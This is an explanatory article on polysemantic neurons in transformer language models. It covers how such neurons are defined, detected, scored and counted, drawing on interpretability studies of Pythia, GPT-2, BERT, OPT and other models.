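# Polysemantic neurons in transformers: whether single neurons respond to several concepts, and which neurons drive behaviour

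## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what counts as responding to several concepts?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several concepts. Such neurons are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The simplest explanation of a network would label each unit with the concept it detects, such as dogs or French. If a unit responds to two concepts, a label naming only one is at best incomplete, and an engineer who switches the unit off to remove one concept may damage the other.

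An early example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that one of its units, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They interpreted these as separate things rather than one hidden common property. They also pointed out that such neurons make a network's connections hard to study. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can study one at a time. InceptionV1 is not a transformer, so 4e:55 illustrates the phenomenon but is not evidence about language models.

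### One token through one block

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", for example, the last token is "is". The model first looks up a vector for that token. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream by taking dot products with learned weights, and adds its output to the stream.

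The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block changes it twice. First, the attention layer moves information between positions, so that the stream at "is" comes to carry something about Ireland. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes every position separately through a wide hidden layer. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream at "is" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and in a good model "Dublin" scores high.

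The neurons are in the MLP layer. Write $x$ for the stream as it stands after attention, and leave out bias terms and the rescaling that comes before each layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, then express the layer's work as a sum over its $N$ neurons:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{u=1}^{N} n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g\big(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x\big)$$

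Each $u$ is one neuron. Its input weights $w^{\text{in}}_u$ are a direction in the residual stream, and their dot product with the stream measures how far the stream points that way. The nonlinearity $g$, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, converts the dot product into the neuron's activation $n_u$. The output weights $w^{\text{out}}_u$ are another direction, and the neuron adds $n_u$ times that direction to the stream. The Pythia language models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) range from about 12,000 neurons in a model with 70 million parameters to about 524,000 in one with 6.9 billion.

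A neuron is one unit of the MLP layer, measured just after $g$. Gurnee et al. and Ferrando et al. use the word only in this sense. Other researchers use it for any coordinate of any internal vector, including the residual stream, which makes their results hard to compare.

In the equation, the input weights determine what the neuron responds to and the output weights determine what it does, a distinction that a phrase like "the Ireland neuron" hides. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. The paper compares the input and output directions of neurons in 12 language models. In the early and middle layers, the output tends to point the same way as the input, so the neuron strengthens what it has detected. In the last layers, the output tends to point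 the opposite way, so the neuron weakens what it has detected. Two neurons that activate on the same texts can therefore have opposite effects on the model.

Many recent models, among them Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use a gated version of the neuron. It has two sets of input weights and multiplies the results:

$$n_u = g\big(w^{\text{gate}}_u \cdot x\big)\,\big(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x\big)$$

When this activation is negative, which it can be strongly, the neuron subtracts its output direction instead of adding it. Call the two dot products $a$ and $b$. When $a$ is large and positive, $g$ leaves it nearly unchanged, so the activation is close to $ab$. Since $ab = \tfrac14[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2]$, large positive activations correspond to the sum of the two input directions and large negative ones to their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore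 counts every gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. A study that ignores the sign may record two distinct, clear responses as a single unclear one.

### Why a single neuron might mean something

A concept could just as well correspond to a combination of two hundred neurons as to a single one, so it is not obvious that individual neurons are worth studying. The argument for studying them depends on $g$.

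If the layer had no nonlinearity and simply multiplied its input by two matrices, $xW_1W_2$, the coordinates of the vector in the middle would be arbitrary. One could apply any rotation $O$ to that vector and undo it in the next step, $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$, without changing the output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of a change of coordinates. A system stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If "noun" becomes (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" becomes (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" becomes (6, −2.5, 1), with compensating changes elsewhere, the system behaves the same even though each coordinate now involves all three concepts.

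A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this manoeuvre. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). So the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The axes are the neurons, and there is some reason to expect training to align what the model represents with them, because properties on separate neurons pass through $g$ without affecting one another.

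Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis only as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron means anything. Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons with arbitrary directions in Pythia. For two-word phrases such as "social security", they trained classifiers that could use just one number at a time, either the activation of a single neuron or a random mixture of the activations of all the neurons in the layer. The 50 best neurons predicted the phrase better than the 50 best mixtures did, so the neurons are more informative than arbitrary directions. But they don't each have a single meaning, since many of the neurons that picked out these phrases also fired on a wide variety of unrelated ones.

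The residual stream has no nonlinearity of this kind. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a full matrix, so one could rotate the stream and build the inverse rotation into those matrices without changing what the model computes. In theory, a single coordinate of the stream is therefore no more likely to mean something than a random direction. In practice, though, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They then trained versions in which a fixed random rotation separated the stream from the computation inside the layers. These performed about as well as the original, and the excess of extreme values disappeared from the stream.

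They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update of each parameter separately and so treats the stored axes as special. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes how Adam differs from plain stochastic gradient descent. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Such effects do not make stream coordinates good candidates for concepts. A study that calls these coordinates "neurons" is about a different object, and there is less reason to expect each coordinate to have a single meaning.

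### What counts as several concepts

A concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "dog" or "written in French". A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not anybody has a name for it. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for a property that most humans would recognise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) nearly reverse the definitions above in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They allow concepts that no human vocabulary covers, and tie features to the concepts that humans can interpret. The distinction is useful because a neuron may track one feature that people would describe as several concepts.

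A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several. Definitions differ on whether those concepts must be unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues say they must. They call a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons "faceted", because these things share a meaning, and one that fires for dice and poetry polysemantic. They concede that "shared meaning" is a subjective test for now. Barez and colleagues require only two distinct concepts, but the neuron's activation must be large for both, and altering it must change the model's behaviour with respect to both.

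The same neuron can be polysemantic under one of these definitions and not under another. The cutlery neuron could count as polysemantic under Barez and colleagues' definition but would not under Gurnee and colleagues'. A neuron that fires on dice and on poetry, but whose removal changes nothing, would count as polysemantic only under Gurnee and colleagues' definition. Studies using different definitions can therefore report very different percentages of polysemantic neurons without contradicting each other.

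An activation is a number, so deciding whether a neuron responds to a concept requires a cut-off. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLP layer using rarely active features. The neurons were about as monosemantic as the transcoder's features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so across the whole range of activations. A neuron's broader activations fell into several clusters, each with its own meaning. A researcher who looks only at the top examples could therefore call a neuron monosemantic when someone who samples more widely would call it polysemantic.

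Polysemanticity means that one neuron responds to several concepts. A single feature can also correspond to a combination of neurons, in which case it has a distributed representation. The combination may be as small as two to five neurons or as large as the whole layer.

Superposition is a claim about the layer as a whole, namely that it represents more features than it has dimensions. In the linear picture that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$, taken here to have length one, and a strength $s_i$, and the layer's activation vector is the sum $h = \sum_i s_i v_i$. Reading feature $j$ back with a dot product gives

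$$v_j \cdot h = s_j + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The last term is interference, the effect of other features on the reading of this one. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other. But a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ such directions, so with more than $d$ features, some directions must overlap.

Neurons can be polysemantic, and features distributed, without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could lie at 45 degrees to the axes, along (1, 1) and (1, −1); gated neurons allow the negative value. Both neurons respond to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed. But there are only two features in two dimensions and their directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition and no interference. Three features in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, would be in superposition.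 Each pair of directions would have a dot product of −½, so any feature at full strength would lower the reading of each of the others by half a unit.

Gurnee and colleagues describe polysemanticity and distributed representation as local properties, which a researcher can demonstrate by studying one neuron or one feature. Superposition is global, and showing it conclusively requires finding more features than there are neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one, but a polysemantic neuron by itself does not establish superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they note that polysemantic neurons can arise even where there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

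### Probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. Training a probe on each neuron separately identifies the neurons whose activations best predict whether the concept is present in the input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not whether the model uses that information.

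Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average and measuring how much worse the model performs. Gurnee and colleagues set neurons that fire on French text to zero. Zeroing a single neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average in the smallest Pythia model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The error on text in other languages barely changed.

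A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. It encodes the activation vector $h$ as a longer vector $z$, then decodes $z$ into $D(z)$, an approximation of $h$. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero.

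Some of the reasoning that made SAEs and transcoders popular now looks hasty. Researchers adopted them largely because they regarded neurons as too muddled to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the learned features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies made up roughly half of all feature activity. Researchers who switch from neurons to learned features may therefore still be studying many of the same neurons.

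Statements about polysemantic neurons mix three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. The first is how much concepts share neurons, under a stated definition and in a stated model. The second is whether the sharing follows human categories, so that "cat" shares neurons with "dog" but not with "tax law". The third is whether the neurons that drive the behaviour linked to a concept are those that best predict the concept or a minority that serve many concepts. A layer could consist almost entirely of shared neurons and still group concepts in ways that no person would. Removing the neuron that best predicts "dog" might not change what the model writes about dogs.

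## How can one tell whether a neuron responds to more than one concept?

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) distinguish two approaches to this question in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. Some researchers start with a neuron and look for the concepts that activate it, while others start with a concept and rank neurons by how well they track it. Starting with a neuron can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test, but someone has to decide what the activating texts have in common. Starting with a concept requires less judgement, but it needs labelled examples and misses responses to anything unlabelled.

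### Reading the top examples

The simplest method is to run the model on a large body of text, list the ten or twenty passages that most activated a neuron, and look for a common theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can be badly misleading. BERT is an early transformer that encodes sentences rather than continuing them, and "neuron" here means one of the 768 coordinates of its final hidden state, not a unit of an MLP layer. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they reported historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear theme, but that theme would have depended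 on the collection.

Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four text collections, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. However, the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for directions chosen at random, so these results do not establish that each neuron responds to two or three concepts.

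Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to BERT placing similar sentences close together. If one question about a song lies far out along some direction, other questions about songs do too, so the top examples look coherent whether or not the direction has anything to do with songs. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster at the far end differs between collections.

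Counting words over the whole range of activations gave more consistent results. Within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose in 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. BERT therefore has some directions with a stable meaning, but far fewer than results from a single collection would suggest.

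The BERT result concerns coordinates of the hidden state, but Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem in MLP neurons. One of their neurons for two-word phrases responds to "prime factors", among many other things. But when they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those examples would have concluded that the neuron responds to a fragment of German.

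The opposite mistake is also possible. If a direction combines ten concepts equally, the ten sentences that activate it most may include one for each concept, and a reader will see no pattern.

### Testing a neuron against a concept

A single-neuron probe treats activation above some cut-off as a prediction that the concept is present. Let TP be the number of examples that contain the concept and activate the neuron, FP the number that activate it without containing the concept, and FN the number that contain the concept without activating it. Then

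$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are in French, and that a neuron fires on all of them and on 150 others. As a detector of French, the neuron has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. If the other 150 texts are in Spanish and Italian, the neuron may respond to a single concept, "Romance language", which is broader than the one the researcher tested. If they are recipes and chess games, the neuron is polysemantic. The scores are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to read the 150 texts to tell which is true.

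A neuron can have higher recall than precision for a concept either because it also responds to closely related concepts or because it is polysemantic. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision whose other activations fell mostly on closely related grammatical forms, such as past participles in certain clauses. Their polysemantic neurons for two-word phrases also had higher recall than precision.

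A high F1 score does not guarantee that a neuron responds only to the tested concept, either. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The discrepancy arises because titles make up a much larger share of the test than of running text. Suppose a test has 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 others, and the neuron fires on every title token and 2% of the others. Its precision is then 98%. In running text where one token in a hundred belongs to a title, 1,000 title tokens come with 99,000 others. The neuron fires on 1,980 of those, so its precision drops to 34%. The real neuron's remaining activations were on section titles, so it too responded to one broader concept rather than several.

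The contrast examples, meaning those without the concept, also determine which concept a neuron appears to respond to. For example, a researcher might test a neuron that fires on every person's name by comparing 100 politicians' names with 900 random tokens, five of which happen to be names. The researcher will measure a precision of 95% and may conclude that the neuron responds specifically to politicians. If the contrast examples are instead the names of 900 athletes and actors, the same neuron has a precision of 10%. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a test made up only of names cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one that fires on all political content.

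Near misses like these identify the tested concept precisely, but they are unlikely to reveal a second, unrelated one. A neuron that responds to both politicians and knitting patterns would pass both of the politician tests above. Detecting its response to knitting patterns requires a wide sample of text unrelated to politics.

### Scoring written explanations

Nobody can read the top examples for half a million neurons, so researchers have language models describe each neuron and then score the descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scoring methods. It illustrates the problem of scoring with a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

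| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision and recall are defined as in the formulas above (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names). Intersection over union is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It is the only one of the three measures that scores the correct explanation, "pet", above the others, since "animal" has the same precision as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" have the same recall.

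They then ran two tests on all 18 scores. In the first, they deleted half of the correct labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the second, they added as many false labels as there were correct ones to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Five scores reliably did: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

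If a neuron responds to cats and to tax law, the explanation "cats" is too narrow. Its recall is still high, because every text about cats activates the neuron, and a researcher who checks it by generating texts about cats will never discover the response to tax law. Another common practice, testing on a mixture of top examples and random ones, can fail to detect that an explanation is too broad. With 25 of each, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons, compared with nearly 100% under ordinary random sampling. A vague description that covers several unrelated concepts can therefore score well and make the neuron appear to have one broad meaning.

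A stricter test is whether a neuron fires on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-4-written explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

A single description may be too few to capture what a neuron responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each neuron five. Its method takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. A neuron counts as more polysemantic if its five descriptions are unlike one another. Because every neuron gets five clusters, the number of descriptions doesn't show how many concepts a neuron responds to. Only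 the similarity score indicates polysemanticity, and it depends on the quality of the descriptions.

The quality of neuron descriptions varies. A description succeeds if the neuron is more active on a text written to fit it than on a control text, which would happen half the time by chance. For MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the average description succeeded 52% of the time. Descriptions of the same Llama neuron were often about as different from one another as descriptions picked at random, which could mean that the neurons respond to many concepts or that the descriptions are bad. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 64% for an older method that writes only one. Part of that gain comes from having five tries, since the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons succeeded 65% of the time.

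*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. GPT-4o reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, drafts broad descriptions and splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites each meaning's description for up to five rounds, each time producing eight candidates and keeping the best. The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the description. The ranges below cover four layers per model.

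| Model | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

NeuronScope consistently scores about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than its single-pass version, which splits each neuron into exactly the same meanings but omits the rewriting. The gains therefore show that rewriting helps, but they are not evidence that splitting does. Liu and colleagues also compare their output with that of an outside method that writes one description per neuron, but they only print the descriptions side by side, without scores. Some improvement from rewriting is to be expected, because it selects candidates by the same score used to report the results.

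The counts of meanings need even more caution. For one Llama neuron that responds to place names, NeuronScope lists three meanings: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These are one concept at three levels of breadth. For another neuron it lists six meanings, all to do with program code, and two of them describe the start of a comment. Gurnee and colleagues' definition requires unrelated concepts, so neither list shows that the neuron is polysemantic. The study also covers only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these may not be typical.

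### Counting shared neurons

Another approach compares concepts in pairs. The researcher scores every neuron for each concept, keeps the highest-scoring few per cent, and counts how many neurons the two sets share. Two sets of sizes $K_1$ and $K_2$, drawn at random from $N$ neurons, share on average

$$\frac{K_1 K_2}{N}$$

In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a top-5% set has 154 members, and two unrelated sets share $154 \times 154 / 3072 \approx 8$ of them by chance. A top-30% set has 922 members, and two unrelated sets share about 277, or 30% of each. A report that two concepts "share 30% of their neurons" therefore describes an overlap well above chance if the sets are top-5%, but no more than chance if they are top-30%. If the researcher divides the overlap by the size of the combined set rather than the size of one set, the chance level falls to 2.6% for top-5% sets and 18% for top-30% sets.

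The overlap expected by chance also varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 neurons for the top-5% sets. A study of 100 unrelated concepts compares 4,950 pairs, and about 45 of these will share 15 or more neurons by chance alone, nearly double the average. Selecting the pairs with the most overlap afterwards can therefore easily make unrelated concepts look related.

This assumes that every neuron is equally likely to enter a set, which isn't true of real neurons. Suppose that 50 of the 3,072 neurons are strongly active on almost any text. If the researcher ranks neurons by their average activation, those 50 enter every set. The other 104 places in each set go to neurons that differ from concept to concept, and the sets for two unrelated concepts share about four of these. The two sets therefore share about 54 of their 154 neurons, or 35%, which is seven times the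 chance level.

Suppose each concept has a set of neurons, and neuron $i$ belongs to the sets of a fraction $p_i$ of all concepts. Two unrelated concepts then share $\sum_i p_i^2$ neurons on average. For a given average set size, this overlap is smallest when all the $p_i$ are equal. Ranking neurons by how much more active they are on the concept than on contrast texts excludes those that are always on. To account for neurons that respond to many concepts, the fairer baseline is to reshuffle the sets while keeping the number of sets each neuron belongs to.

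Ranking has a further drawback, which no baseline corrects. It returns 154 neurons for every concept, even one that the layer does not represent.

### Calibrated concept profiles

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) combines several of these precautions in one procedure. It studies MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and its concepts are elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. For each concept, a generator writes three sets of prompts. Set A contains the concept in its proper role. Set B contains the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. The generator samples the surroundings, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in a corpus of about 250,000 Python files. It logs every sample, so other researchers can see exactly which contrast a result is based on.

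Set C supplies the unit of measurement. Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and spread of neuron $i$'s activation $a_i$ on ordinary code, at the same kind of position in the prompt. The neuron's entry in the profile is

$$\text{profile}_i = \operatorname{mean}_A\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_B\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to the loop exceeds its response to the bare word by twice the neuron's usual variation. The difference is scaled this way because a raw difference of 0.5 would be large for a neuron that usually varies by 0.2 but negligible for one that usually varies by 10. A neuron that is equally active on everything gets an entry near zero, even if its activation is strong.

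The generator then draws a fresh set of prompts to show how much a concept's profile changes when only the surrounding text changes. The two profiles of a concept had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means identical in direction. The second draw also gives an upper reference point for the overlap between top-5% sets. Two draws for the `for` loop share 87% of their neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance. The `for` of a loop and the `for` of a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list, share 25% to 27%, which is about five times chance but less than a third of the overlap between the two loop draws.

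Wilam requires the profiles to pass two null checks before interpreting them. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set, so both should produce only small profiles. For the 31 concepts tested, the real profile was at least six times as large as the 95th percentile of profile sizes from either check.

Such a check works only if the randomisation destroys the structure being tested. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) measures how cleanly a unit's top examples fall into clusters in an image classifier that is not a transformer. For this part of its index, the paper compares the data with rotated copies. But rotation preserves all the distances between points, so the copies contain the same clusters and the comparison cannot show whether a cluster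 is spurious.

In Wilam's procedure, probes that read a whole layer of MLP neurons told set A from set B with a median accuracy of 80% even in a version of the model with random weights. A probe can therefore succeed on a concept that the model has not learned. In the trained model, probes on the residual stream were more than 99% accurate for most concepts, so their accuracy is almost no use for comparing concepts.

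The profiles still depend on choices of method. Changing the proportions of the surroundings moved the typical profile more than twice as far as drawing a fresh sample did. Measuring each neuron's ordinary spread over coarser groups of positions replaced 13% to 27% of the neurons selected for the typical concept. For eight compound statements, including `for` and `if`, sets A and B also differed in the other code they contained, so those profiles partly reflect that code. The evidence so far comes from one model and one programming language.

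The procedure also does not remove the unevenness that inflates overlap. Neurons selected for many other concepts are selected for the `for` loop at up to five times the 5% rate. If a tenth of all neurons each appeared in a quarter of all sets, two unrelated top-5% sets would share about 14% of their members instead of 5%. A neuron that appears in many sets may be polysemantic, but it could also be responding to a single property that many Python constructs share, and we cannot tell which from its profile entries alone.

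## How common are neurons that respond to several concepts?

Researchers have found polysemantic neurons in tiny language models and in models with billions of parameters, but there is no reliable estimate of what share of neurons are polysemantic. Most published counts are of unusually simple neurons, such as those that fire on one word or fit a one-sentence description. The remaining neurons may respond to several concepts, to one concept that is hard to describe, or to nothing.

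### Phrases and contexts in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of European Parliament documents, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, and the occupations of named people. For each property and layer, they trained probes on at most $k$ neurons, lowering $k$ from 256 to 1. If a probe works well with $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to predict the property.

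The clearest polysemantic neurons were early-layer neurons that respond to a particular two-word phrase but also fire on many unrelated phrases. The team tested 21 phrases that mean something different from their parts. For each phrase, they found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from pairs sharing only one of its words, such as "social security" from "social media". The neuron for "prime factors" described earlier also responds to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

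The model can still identify a phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" from nearly every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose, for example, that each neuron fires at strength 1 on a thousand phrases, and that only "social security" activates all three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for any other phrase.

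Gurnee and colleagues examined the weights to judge how widespread this is. Before applying the nonlinearity, each neuron adds a constant, called its bias, to the dot product of its input weights with the residual stream. To fire on a full phrase but not on partial matches, a neuron needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias. This combination was far more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers, so they infer that these layers use much more superposition than the rest.

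The researchers found neurons in the middle layers that seem dedicated to a single context, such as French text, US patents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go. The French ablation described in the first section supports this interpretation, because if the zeroed neurons had also served an unrelated context, the model should have become worse there too.

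That evidence is weaker for large models. In the largest, the effect on French itself was so small that a side effect on rarer text would be easy to miss. The neurons also don't match their concepts exactly. The French neuron fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues regard these neurons as apparently monosemantic but don't claim to have proved it, since a neuron could have a second response so rare that it never shows up in random samples.

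As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a single neuron, while there was little change for parts of speech and two-word phrases. Some of the simplest properties were easiest to predict from one neuron in the smallest models, possibly because neurons split as models grow. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting online. None of those separate neurons predicts "all capitals" well, so a probe's score can fall because neurons have become more specific rather than more polysemantic.

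Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons respond to one concept and others to several, but their study doesn't show how common either kind is. They chose neurons that predicted a concept on a list, so the neurons they examined are not a random sample of the layer.

### How many neurons have a short description?

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied all 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which have nothing obvious in common. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's activations and focused on a set of 4,096 features. They compared these features with the neurons, with the help of human raters, and concluded that the features were more monosemantic.

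This kind of comparison ranks neurons below SAE features, but it doesn't give the percentage of neurons that are polysemantic. The model was also small. It had only 512 neurons, and Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of varied text, so its neurons probably have to serve more purposes than neurons in a model with hundreds of thousands of them.

The largest count comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations, wrote a short explanation, and then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real values. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that captured more than half of the variance, which means a score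 above about 0.71. Just over 1,000 neurons (0.3%) scored at least 0.8.

The score depends on the explainer as well as the neuron, so the other 98% aren't necessarily polysemantic. OpenAI reported that scores for the same neurons rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and again when GPT-4 revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples. Even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those that people wrote. OpenAI suggested that a neuron with a low score might be highly polysemantic, or might represent one concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

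A good score doesn't establish that a neuron is monosemantic either. As the previous section described, Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reexamined neuron 3815 in layer 47, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic", and gave it several unrelated descriptions, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences and opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a".

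But the new descriptions are also open to doubt, because PRISM selects passages by their average activation over 512 tokens. If a neuron fires at strength 5 on one token and is silent on the other 511, the passage's average is about 0.01. A passage with a constant activation of 0.02 would rank higher, even if it did not contain that token. The selected passages may therefore reflect the neuron's background activity rather than what makes it fire strongly.

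### Dead neurons and word detectors

Counting is easier in models that use ReLU, because an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran each model on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal documents, forum posts and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. These layers were in the first half of the network, while nearly all neurons in the second half fired at least sometimes.

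Some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Either way, the percentage of neurons reported as polysemantic depends on whether they are counted. Suppose that 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and half of the others are polysemantic. A study would then report 50% if it sampled only active neurons, but 15% if it sampled from the whole layer.

Voita and colleagues also counted neurons that detect particular tokens. To qualify, a neuron had to have at most five trigger tokens and fire at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared (recall). At least 95% of its activations also had to be on those tokens (precision). The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million, but together they detect more than 10,000 different tokens.

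The triggers are usually forms of one word. One neuron fires on "school", "School" and "schools", and another fires on "he", "him" and "himself". A researcher who treated every token as a separate concept would call these neurons polysemantic, but most people would say each has one meaning.

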